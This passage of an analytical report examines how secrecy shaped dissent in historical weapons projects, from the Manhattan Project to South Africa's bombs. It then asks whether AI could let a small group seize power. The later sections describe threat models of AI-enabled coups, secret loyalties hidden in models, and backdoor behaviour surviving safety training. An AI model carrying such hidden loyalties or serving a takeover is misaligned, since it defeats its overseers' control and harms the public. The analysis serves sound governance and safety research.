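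Holding people personally accountable for a decision may help in some circumstances. Esser describes experiments by Marceline Kroon and colleagues in which groups that expected to justify their decisions found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. The researchers argued that accountability would help a group anxious to avoid failure, but not one excited by the prospect of a great success. They hadn't tested the claim about excited groups, which deserves a test because an AI company about to release a remarkable model may well be in that state.

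Janis's other well-known remedy is a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with such a critique than with only an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent worked better than a devil's advocate. Groups discussing a personal-injury case thought of more original solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played the part. In a related experiment, the role-player mainly prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they felt they had heard the other side and could stop worrying about it.

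Nemeth's experiments measured people's ideas, not whether their decisions turned out well. Work on hidden profiles partly fills this gap. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2006 that groups whose members began with different preferences found the best answer more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had initially preferred it. Disagreement led members to discuss the facts more thoroughly.

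Companies can get sincere disagreement by hiring people with different views, keeping them after they have been difficult, and asking for their opinions on important decisions. Assigning someone to disagree on the morning of a meeting doesn't create it. In 1961 Kennedy had a sincere dissenter, Arthur Schlesinger, in the room when he was deciding on the Bay of Pigs invasion. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked his advisers one by one to vote for or against the invasion, but he passed over Schlesinger, whose objections he already knew.

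## What happened inside earlier secret weapons projects

Schlesinger sat in the same room as the president, but people with doubts about secret weapons projects have often worked in another city, under orders not to discuss the work with anyone who could change it. These projects are some of the closest precedents for a small group controlling a technology that most of the world doesn't know exists. To compare them, it helps to ask who knew about the project, who could object, whether objections reached the person deciding, and who controlled the weapon afterwards.

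The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, has by far the best records. It began with very little oversight. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains in the overview *The Manhattan Project* that all information about the bomb reached President Franklin Roosevelt through one man, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science. In 1942 Bush recommended an all-out effort costing $400 million, and Roosevelt approved it, apparently without consulting anyone else. The German army considered the same question that year and decided that a bomb would cost too much and take too long. Wellerstein thinks that if more people had had a say in Washington, the United States might easily have delayed the project or never started it.

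The small group in charge of the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in three years, which supporters of small groups can cite in their favour. But it hurried because its members sincerely believed that Germany might be ahead, when Germany had only a modest reactor programme.

### Who knew about the atomic bomb

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers learned only what their own jobs required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The main exception was Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly talks among the senior scientists because they couldn't solve hard problems without them. Groves therefore accepted that secrecy could get in the way of correcting technical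 mistakes, but he made no such exception for discussing what to do with the bomb.

In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the Manhattan Project through a harmless-looking clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The Truman Committee, a Senate committee that investigated wartime waste, once decided to inspect the project's site at Pasco, in Washington State. The War Department refused, according to a 1945 memorandum published by IEER (2015), an American research institute. Harry Truman, the senator the committee was named after, knew very little about the bomb when he became president on Roosevelt's death in April 1945.

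Soviet intelligence knew much more, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing it information for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Compartmentalization probably kept a great deal from Germany and Japan, and it worked very well at keeping information from Congress. It was less effective against a trusted scientist at Los Alamos, the one site where people talked freely.

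Truman had his first full briefing on 25 April. Wellerstein's 2025 book on Truman, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, and the documents he has published with it describe a meeting of 45 minutes at most, in which the new president had to absorb a 23-page memorandum from Groves and one from Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers, and Stimson replied that they couldn't explain it any more concisely.

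### A committee and a lunch

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior civilians, to advise on using the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Four of the project's leading scientists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, formed a Scientific Panel to assist it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the committee wanted the panel's expertise but also hoped to appease scientists who were uneasy about using the bomb.

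Lawrence suggested showing the Japanese what the bomb could do before using it on them. Committee members discussed this over lunch and rejected it, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a US Energy Department history. They feared that the bomb might not go off, or that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area. They also thought a demonstration would waste the new weapon's shock value. These objections were sensible, but the committee had little time over lunch to look for ways round them.

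The committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. The target was partly military, but the workers' families would be in the houses. The historian Barton Bernstein reads the recommendation as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, as Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents.

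### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

On 2 June Compton told staff at the project's Chicago laboratory what the Interim Committee had found, and seven of them, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a reply. They described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that other countries could catch up within years however well America kept its secrets, so only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

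They wrote that even if no treaty could prevent an arms race, America should delay its start, because rivals would enter more slowly if they had to guess whether a bomb would work.

Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson with a note questioning its recommendations. Four days later the Scientific Panel, which included Compton, gave its advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel acknowledged that its colleagues disagreed about using the bomb and that scientists had no special competence in politics or war. But it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June. Five days later Stimson's assistant gave him a summary of the Franck Report's main arguments.

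The objection reached Stimson only as a summary, with a covering note by someone who disagreed with it. There is no good evidence that Truman saw it. The panel may still have been right about a demonstration, since Japan's leaders remained divided over surrender even after two cities had been destroyed and the Soviet Union had declared war. The objectors themselves doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will. But their argument about the arms race deserved a separate answer, which the panel's two-page memorandum hardly gave.

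Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the committee, also dissented. On 27 June he asked that Japan be given a preliminary warning. Burr reports a dispute over whether Bard ever raised this with Truman. One historian cites evidence that they discussed it, but Bard later denied meeting the president, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago who helped write the Franck Report, tried to reach Truman directly. He had helped to start the American programme by drafting a letter that Albert Einstein signed and sent to Roosevelt. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to the president. Szilard then wrote a petition. His first draft opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States*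 (Szilard, 1945), the final version, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of peace and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) follows Szilard's petition from site to site. Most of the project's workers couldn't have considered signing, because they didn't know they were making a bomb. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, saying its text revealed that a usable weapon existed. The physicist Edward Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer, who a month earlier had advised the government to use the bomb, persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

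Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August and then sent it to Stimson's office. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

The petition might not have changed Truman's mind. By the time of the bombing, the Allies had publicly demanded Japan's surrender and set out terms, though without detail about the emperor. Japan hadn't accepted them, and Truman could have decided that this met most of the petition's conditions. Still, the officer keenest to use the bomb controlled the only permitted way to object to it.

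The army later drew up lists that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates they left the project. According to the published transcript of the petition, officials probably used the lists for retaliation. Few signers were able to continue in weapons work, though some no longer wanted to.

### A resignation without a reason

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to prevent Germany from having the only bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls learning towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and asking to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He showed that its details were false, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about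 his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Rotblat says scientific curiosity was the reason his colleagues gave most often for staying. They wanted to see whether the bomb worked before debating its use. Others hoped it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. In his view, most were content to let other people decide how the bomb would be used.

This is Rotblat's own account, published in 1985, and it may be too neat. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and found it convenient to remove team members who weren't British citizens. If Brown is right, the departure is weaker evidence about conscience, but it is just as relevant to secrecy, because a resignation can warn other people only if they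 know the reason for it.

### What Truman thought he had approved

On 25 July General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, sent the order to attack. *Handy to Spaatz* (Handy, 1945) authorised the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August, and to drop more "as soon as made ready". Stimson and General George Marshall, the chief of staff, had approved the order, but Truman signed nothing. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* (The President and the Bomb) recounts that Groves, who had drafted the order, later called the president's decision "one of noninterference".

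On paper, Britain could veto American use of the bomb. Under a 1943 agreement, neither country could use it against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in early July 1945, after the Interim Committee had already recommended cancelling the clause.

Truman intervened over Kyoto, the old imperial capital and the planners' preferred target, after Stimson asked him to help spare it. In his diary for 25 July, Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors and "not women and children". He also wrote that the target would be "a purely military one", but Hiroshima was a city of about 300,000 people.

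Wellerstein argues in his 2025 book that Truman believed what he wrote. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), Wellerstein thinks Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and left Truman believing that the choice was between a city and a military base. Truman may not have expected two bombs within days of each other either. A telegram he discussed with Stimson on 24 July gave dates of about 6 and 24 August for the tested plutonium design only, and treated the uranium bomb separately. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a sample announcement prepared for Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

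Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the diary differently. Bernstein and Richard Frank, for example, have suggested that Truman may have been deceiving himself. The diary can't settle which reading is right, because he could have deceived himself while writing it. Either way, nobody around Truman made sure he understood what the bomb would do to Hiroshima.

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that another bomb would be ready from about 17 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. He said the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he didn't like killing "all those kids". The Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* credits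 Groves with recommending a delay. Wellerstein rejects this because records from the time show Groves trying to get the next bomb ready as fast as he could.

Truman kept control of nuclear weapons for the rest of his presidency. A 1946 law put them under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and he resisted the military's requests for them. The armed forces received none until 1951, and no more than nine complete weapons while he was in office. The rule that only the president can order a nuclear attack grew out of this. Truman had found that too few people were thinking about the bomb's victims, and he responded by reserving the decision for himself alone. That restrained the military because he hated the weapon, and it would have worked less well under a president who didn't.

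Once the project was public, scientists found it much easier to object. In October 1945 Truman backed a bill that would have given a new atomic commission sweeping powers. *The Manhattan Project* reports that many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge complained, and this time they could talk to newspapers and members of Congress. The bill failed and was replaced by the law of 1946.

### The hydrogen bomb

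The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had advantages that Szilard lacked. They sat on the General Advisory Committee to the Atomic Energy Commission, which the 1946 law had created and Oppenheimer chaired. They were well known and had access to the secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a weapon that might be a thousand times more powerful.

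The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee met at the end of October 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought that the United States should never make such a bomb, because it could become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing in any light and wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. The five atomic energy commissioners then split three to two against a crash programme, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, took the results to President Truman on 9 November.

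On 31 January 1950, Truman met Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence for about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts about building the hydrogen bomb. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one and, when told they could, said that America had no choice.

The objectors reached Truman within days, but he decided against them. Secrecy still shaped the argument. The committee couldn't publish its reasons, its report stayed secret until 1974, and the public learned of the dispute mainly because a senator let it slip on television. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States would have lost little by waiting, since it could have caught up quickly after any Soviet success. Truman's supporters can answer that nobody could be sure of this in 1950, and that Soviet scientists had already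 begun work on a hydrogen bomb.

The advice also hurt Oppenheimer, the man most closely associated with it. When the commission withdrew his security clearance in 1954, its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Nichols, who had passed Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, signed the letter listing the charges.

### Britain's decision of January 1947

Clement Attlee, Britain's prime minister after the war, put a small committee of ministers in charge of atomic policy. In October 1946 two of them, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, objected that the country couldn't afford a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and changed the course of the meeting by insisting that Britain must have the bomb whatever it cost.

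On 8 January 1947 Attlee convened a different group of six ministers, without Dalton or Cripps, and they decided to build an atomic bomb. The full cabinet had no say. Attlee later said he didn't think some of his colleagues were fit to be trusted with such secrets. Parliament learned of the work in May 1948, from a short answer by the defence minister. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that the government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament.

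Patrick Blackett, a physicist and wartime adviser, argued in a 1945 memorandum that a British bomb would make the country less secure. Attlee read it and dismissed it as the work of a layman in politics and war. Attlee had a point about Blackett's expertise, but he had also kept the question from most of the politicians who might have taken it up.

The full cabinet might well have agreed with Attlee. Britain had just lost access to American atomic research, and Bevin was persuasive. In 1954, Churchill's full cabinet discussed building a hydrogen bomb over several meetings and approved it. Leaving the full cabinet out in 1947 may therefore have affected how closely ministers examined the cost more than it affected the decision.

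### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified a treaty banning germ weapons, but it secretly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, later Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but nobody copied the note into the official log, and the next shift switched on the machines. Alibek had heard this second-hand, but if it is true, a well-kept log might have prevented the accident.

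Secrecy then made the accident's effects worse. Local doctors had to work out for themselves what was killing their patients. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes, and published their findings in 1993. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s, went to the city with a team after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they mapped where the victims had been on the day of the accident. The public got a reliable explanation only in 1994, fifteen years after the accident, when the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

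Nobody has found evidence of a serious internal attempt to stop the programme after the leak. The army and Biopreparat kept control of it and moved large-scale anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, which Alibek ran. He says that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Few people he met inside the programme had reason to correct him. In December 1991 he inspected American sites, saw no sign of a weapons programme, and changed his mind. He emigrated to the United States the following year.

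### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa's white-minority government built six atomic bombs between the late 1970s and 1989, and had started a seventh. The president, a few ministers, and the officials and technicians who did the work knew about the bombs. Waldo Stumpf, who later headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, estimated that about 1,000 people were involved over the programme's whole life. The Soviet Union had a good source in Dieter Gerhardt, a senior naval officer who spied for it until his arrest in 1983.

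F. W. de Klerk learned of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme as a minister, about ten years before he became president in September 1989, and later said he had never been enthusiastic about it. Within months of taking office, he decided to end it. He asked a group of experts only how to dismantle the bombs, and the work was finished by mid-1991. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993, and international inspectors then confirmed that they no longer existed.

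Secrecy may have made it easier to give up the bombs. De Klerk didn't have to fight an election over the decision, and voters couldn't be attached to weapons they didn't know existed. His motives are disputed. The war in Angola was ending, and he wanted to bring South Africa out of isolation, but many people suspect his government also didn't want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons. Officials destroyed most of the technical records before the announcement, which makes the suspicion hard to test. The country kept the enriched uranium, under international inspection.

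### What secrecy did to dissent and mistakes

| Project | Who could object | Did objections reach the decider? | Who held control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Committee members; staff only through the army | Some reached Stimson; Truman never saw the petition | The president |
| American hydrogen bomb | A legally established committee and five commissioners | Yes, within days | The president |
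| British atomic bomb | Ministers and advisers whom Attlee chose | Yes, but he left two objectors out of the decision | The prime minister and a few ministers |
| Soviet germ weapons | Almost nobody | No known case | The army and Biopreparat |
| South African bombs | A few ministers and officials | De Klerk had his own doubts and became the decider | No one held bombs; the state kept the uranium |

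Objections got furthest when the project's managers couldn't hold them up. Lilienthal could take his directly to Truman, while Szilard needed Groves to pass his on. At Larkfield, an engineer who worried about the training aims would probably have to tell the research head, who had chosen them. A separate route to the board would let the engineer bypass the research head, but the board could still hear the warning and overrule it, as Truman did with the advisory committee's objection in 1950.

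Secrecy also kept doubters from finding one another. A petition is stronger with more signatures, but Szilard could ask only people who already knew what they were building. Rotblat couldn't give his reasons for leaving. Dalton and Cripps couldn't appeal to cabinet colleagues who didn't know there was a decision to make. A leader who hears from one or two isolated critics can easily conclude that almost everyone else agrees with the project.

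People justified several projects by a belief about a rival that few insiders could check. The Americans feared a German bomb, Truman feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Alibek's colleagues feared an American germ weapons programme. Only the fear about the hydrogen bomb was roughly right, but all three served equally well as justification. AI companies use a similar argument about their competitors. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument. That is a sensible precaution, though it would work better if someone also had the job of finding out what the competitors were doing.

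Secret projects handled technical mistakes better, at least where scientists could talk to each other. Los Alamos built a working bomb very quickly, and its weekly talks probably helped. Sverdlovsk handled mistakes badly, but this was partly because of poor record-keeping, which also happens in places with no secrets.

### Where small groups held back

Stimson kept Kyoto off the target list, Truman stopped the atomic bombing after Nagasaki, and de Klerk gave up South Africa's complete nuclear arsenal. People who trust a few careful leaders can fairly cite all three decisions. They might add that a wider public wouldn't necessarily have shown more restraint. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, though many had heard Truman describe Hiroshima as a military base.

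Each of the three men also already had the authority to stop what he disliked, or direct access to someone who had it. Staff with similar feelings could only leave or sign a protest. Their restraint also had limits. Planners put Nagasaki on the target list after Stimson removed Kyoto, so his decision did more to change who died than to reduce how many. Truman acted only after seeing the results of the two bombs, which had by then killed more than 100,000 people.

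Ross reports that Wellerstein thinks Truman may have been the most important anti-nuclear president of the century. Even so, a company that hoped to copy him would be relying on its chief executive to learn from a disaster and still have time to apply the lesson.

### How far these cases apply to AI companies

Five cases can't show how often secrecy leads to bad decisions. Historians are also more likely to know about a fatal anthrax leak or a program described in a defector's memoir than about a minister quietly talking a colleague out of a foolish project, which may have left no record. Many of the accounts come from participants with reputations to protect, including Groves, Alibek and de Klerk. The Manhattan Project also took place during a world war, which made people more willing to accept orders and killing.

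Governments had powers over their staff that companies lack. Groves could threaten people with the Espionage Act, stop them from travelling and have agents follow them. An AI company relies mainly on contracts, pay and loyalty, and a researcher who dislikes its plans can usually move to a competitor. That should make dissent easier, although staff may not use the opportunity.

The weapons projects answered to states. Truman faced voters and Congress, and de Klerk wanted other governments to lift their sanctions. Neither expected to make money from the weapons. An AI company answers partly to owners, who make money when it sells a model and lose money when it holds one back, and its leaders usually own shares themselves. In 1945 Franck and colleagues thought officials might want to use the bomb because taxpayers had already spent so much on it. Investors who have paid for a frontier system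 have an even stronger reason to want it used, and they can sell their shares if the company disappoints them.

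## Could a few people act without anyone else's cooperation?

Each of the weapons projects needed many more people than the few who directed it. The others might have slowed or exposed the work if they had known enough about it to want to. Anyone planning to misuse a frontier system today would also need help, but AI may be able to supply some of it.

### Why leaders have needed helpers

A dictator needs people to censor the news, make arrests, read intelligence reports and run the ministries. Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that any of these people may shirk, steal, leak or join a plot. The most capable are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars could also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore usually chosen loyal people over talented ones and put up with worse government.

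In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers seized Berlin with several thousand soldiers, and the elected government fled. Civil servants wouldn't follow Kapp's orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money. A general strike stopped the trains and cut off the electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days.

Officials also restrain leaders by delaying, leaking or refusing to cooperate. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls such bureaucrats democracy's "quiet sentinels". But they can obstruct lawful policies in the same way.

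Company executives have less power over their staff than dictators do. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. Larkfield's chief executive could dismiss one obstructive engineer, but would struggle to train a model if forty engineers left.

### How AI could take the helpers' place

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean future systems that outperform people across a broad range of work. They expect the danger to come from loyal AI workers, secret loyalties and exclusive access to powerful abilities.

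If AI systems take over the work of soldiers, officials or engineers, somebody has to decide whose orders they follow. The simplest choice is the head of the institution. A human soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can ask a lawyer whether an instruction is legal, but an AI workforce built to obey its leader would do neither. A government might set this up without planning a coup, because it wants its systems to do as they are told, and a later leader could use their obedience to seize power.

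A secret loyalty would give its makers influence where they have no authority. Suppose Larkfield sold its model to an army, a tax office and several banks, and the model secretly favoured the research head. Each customer would believe that it controlled its own copy. The loyalty might also pass to Larkfield's next model if the company used the current one to help build it. No case of a secret loyalty in a frontier system is publicly known. But in 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave test models a hidden behaviour and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove it.

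Exclusive access to an AI system can be dangerous even if the model isn't disloyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a few insiders being the only people who can use superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. OpenAI multiplied its agents a hundredfold within days to prove a theorem. A small group with a more dangerous aim could in principle increase its number of agents just as quickly, without hiring people who might question that aim.

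Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier doubt that a ruler could escape dependence on people this way. AI systems still need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler can't tell whether the engineers are doing this honestly. An engineer could delay a warning or change which threats the system flags. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who eventually sold the throne. Russia seems to have recognised this kind of dependence in 2022. When technology workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

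This objection is stronger for a president than for the head of an AI company. A president who automates the civil service has to trust the engineers, but Larkfield's research head is one of them. Gunitsky also limits the claim to the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects fully autonomous systems soon. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical, and argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

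### How likely is a plot to leak?

The fewer people a plot involves, the fewer might expose it. If each member independently has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to theft by people on a long access list, except that here a leak protects the public. If *p* is 2%, the chance of exposure within a year is 98% with 200 members and 18% with ten. If AI did the work of the other 190, the chance that no member exposes the plot that year would rise from 2% to 82%.

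The 2% is invented, and real rates may be much lower. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated them from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed. These were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated. For each secret, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that exposure was at least 50% likely by then. The results ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 250 in a million for the FBI.

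| Yearly chance that each person exposes the plot | 10 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented) | 18% | 98% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 0.24% | 4.8% |
| 0.000409% (PRISM) | 0.004% | 0.08% |

At either of Grimes's rates, even 200 people would probably keep the secret for a year. But he meant the rates as lower bounds. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, though most probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 knew, the rate would be 100 times higher. On the other hand, he could study only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more likely than they are. South Africa's bomb programme involved about 1,000 people and stayed officially secret for more than a decade, which would have been practically impossible if each of them had a 2% chance per year of telling the public.

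Grimes's own formula gives somewhat different results when leaks are common. It would put the first row at 17% and 63%. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so the chance of exposure within a year never exceeds 63%, however many people are involved. That cap is hard to defend for a large, leaky group, but at the low leak rates he estimated, the two formulas give almost the same results.

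None of the three cases was an attempt to seize power. Such a plot would probably trouble more people's consciences than a surveillance programme that government lawyers had approved, but the plotters would also have more reason to fear one another.

People also probably do not leak independently of one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that fear or close surveillance silences everyone, and a 50% chance that conditions are looser and each person has a 4% yearly chance of talking. The average is still 2%, but the chance that 200 people expose the plot within a year falls from 98% to 50%, because in half the cases nobody talks. For ten people, it falls only from 18% to 17%. A large group therefore offers much less protection if one cause can silence all its members.

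Other links between people could help or hurt the plotters. A leader will pick helpers for their loyalty, not at random. Helpers who each see a small part of the work may not know there is anything to expose, as most Manhattan Project workers didn't. But one resignation can encourage others, so a group may break up quickly even after years of silence.

A leak also has to come before the plot succeeds. If each of ten people has a 2% chance per year of exposing a plot, the chance that any of them exposes it within a month is less than 2%. AI could therefore weaken this check by speeding up the plot as well as by reducing the number of people it needs. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, a podcast host, Hadshar warned that checks designed for the speed at which people act may not hold at the speed of AI.

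### How much staff work AI already does

Anthropic has published more figures than most companies on how much of its code AI writes. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gave different shares, but either would mean that people at the company type only a small part of its software.

Claude's progress is less complete in deciding what to build than in writing code. The Next Web describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. That estimate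 relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" could be interpreted in different ways, but the change within six months is large.

Anthropic still needed its researchers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. If Claude could have replaced most of the staff, the speedup should have been much greater.

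A plot wouldn't require AI to do everybody's job, however. The research head at Larkfield would need to replace only the people whose work would reveal the plot, such as the few engineers who prepare training data. The other employees could keep working as usual and have no chance to object. So the share of the whole company's work that AI does is a poor measure of how many people can still refuse. A better measure would be the number of employees who would have to take part in, or at least see, a change to the training aims. Companies could count these employees, but the figures above don't include that number.

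People who supervise AI systems can still notice something odd, but one engineer reviewing work that twenty people used to write will probably read less of it closely. Leaders can also use AI to watch the staff who remain. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments disliked it so much that they began to drop it in 2019. It caught real corruption, but leaders could just as easily use a similar system to look for employees who were talking to journalists.

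### Rivals, governments and physical force

A company that tried to dominate everyone else would have to outdo its competitors. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another on the main measures of ability. While that lasts, other companies' models can help defend against any one company's model, for example by finding the software flaws it might exploit.

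Cotra doubts that it will last if AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. If progress became ten times faster, a company with a three-month lead would be two and a half years ahead at today's pace. Its rivals might eventually catch up, but a determined group could do a lot in the meantime. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), one of Altman's three possible endings for the race is a company strong enough to shut out every rival and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

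Keeping several companies level would reduce this danger, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves each of them less time to make its models safe. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would end exclusive access but not the company's advantage in chips, and it would have put Mythos Preview on sale before defenders had patched anything.

Governments are a more serious obstacle. They have courts, police and armies, and a data centre is too large to hide easily and needs electricity, which a government could cut off. Anthropic complied with the export-control order of June 2026. Gunitsky recounts that the order barred only foreign nationals, but that the company shut off the two models covered for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

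But officials can act only on what they know. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the voluntary commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. A group inside a company would have most to fear from the government just before the group became too strong to stop, and the government might also know least about the company's newest model at that point.

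Governments may also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to Gunitsky, the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate its flagship data centre. American law would still bind those companies, so Washington would have some influence too. Hadshar wants more than one branch of government to have the best AI systems, so that a legislature or a court doesn't have to rely on a president's or a company's systems to find out what is happening.

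Plotters would eventually need physical force too, unless they could persuade or deceive everyone who might resist. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that modern surveillance doesn't solve this problem, because an autocrat who can see everything still needs people to enforce orders, and those people can disobey.

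Cotra thinks a company with exclusive use of superintelligent labour could plausibly develop weapons that threatened even the US military. It would still have to build them, and factories, materials and test sites are harder to hide than software. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that if armies replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, whoever controls the software could take over an existing force without having to build one. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI couldn't affect every system.

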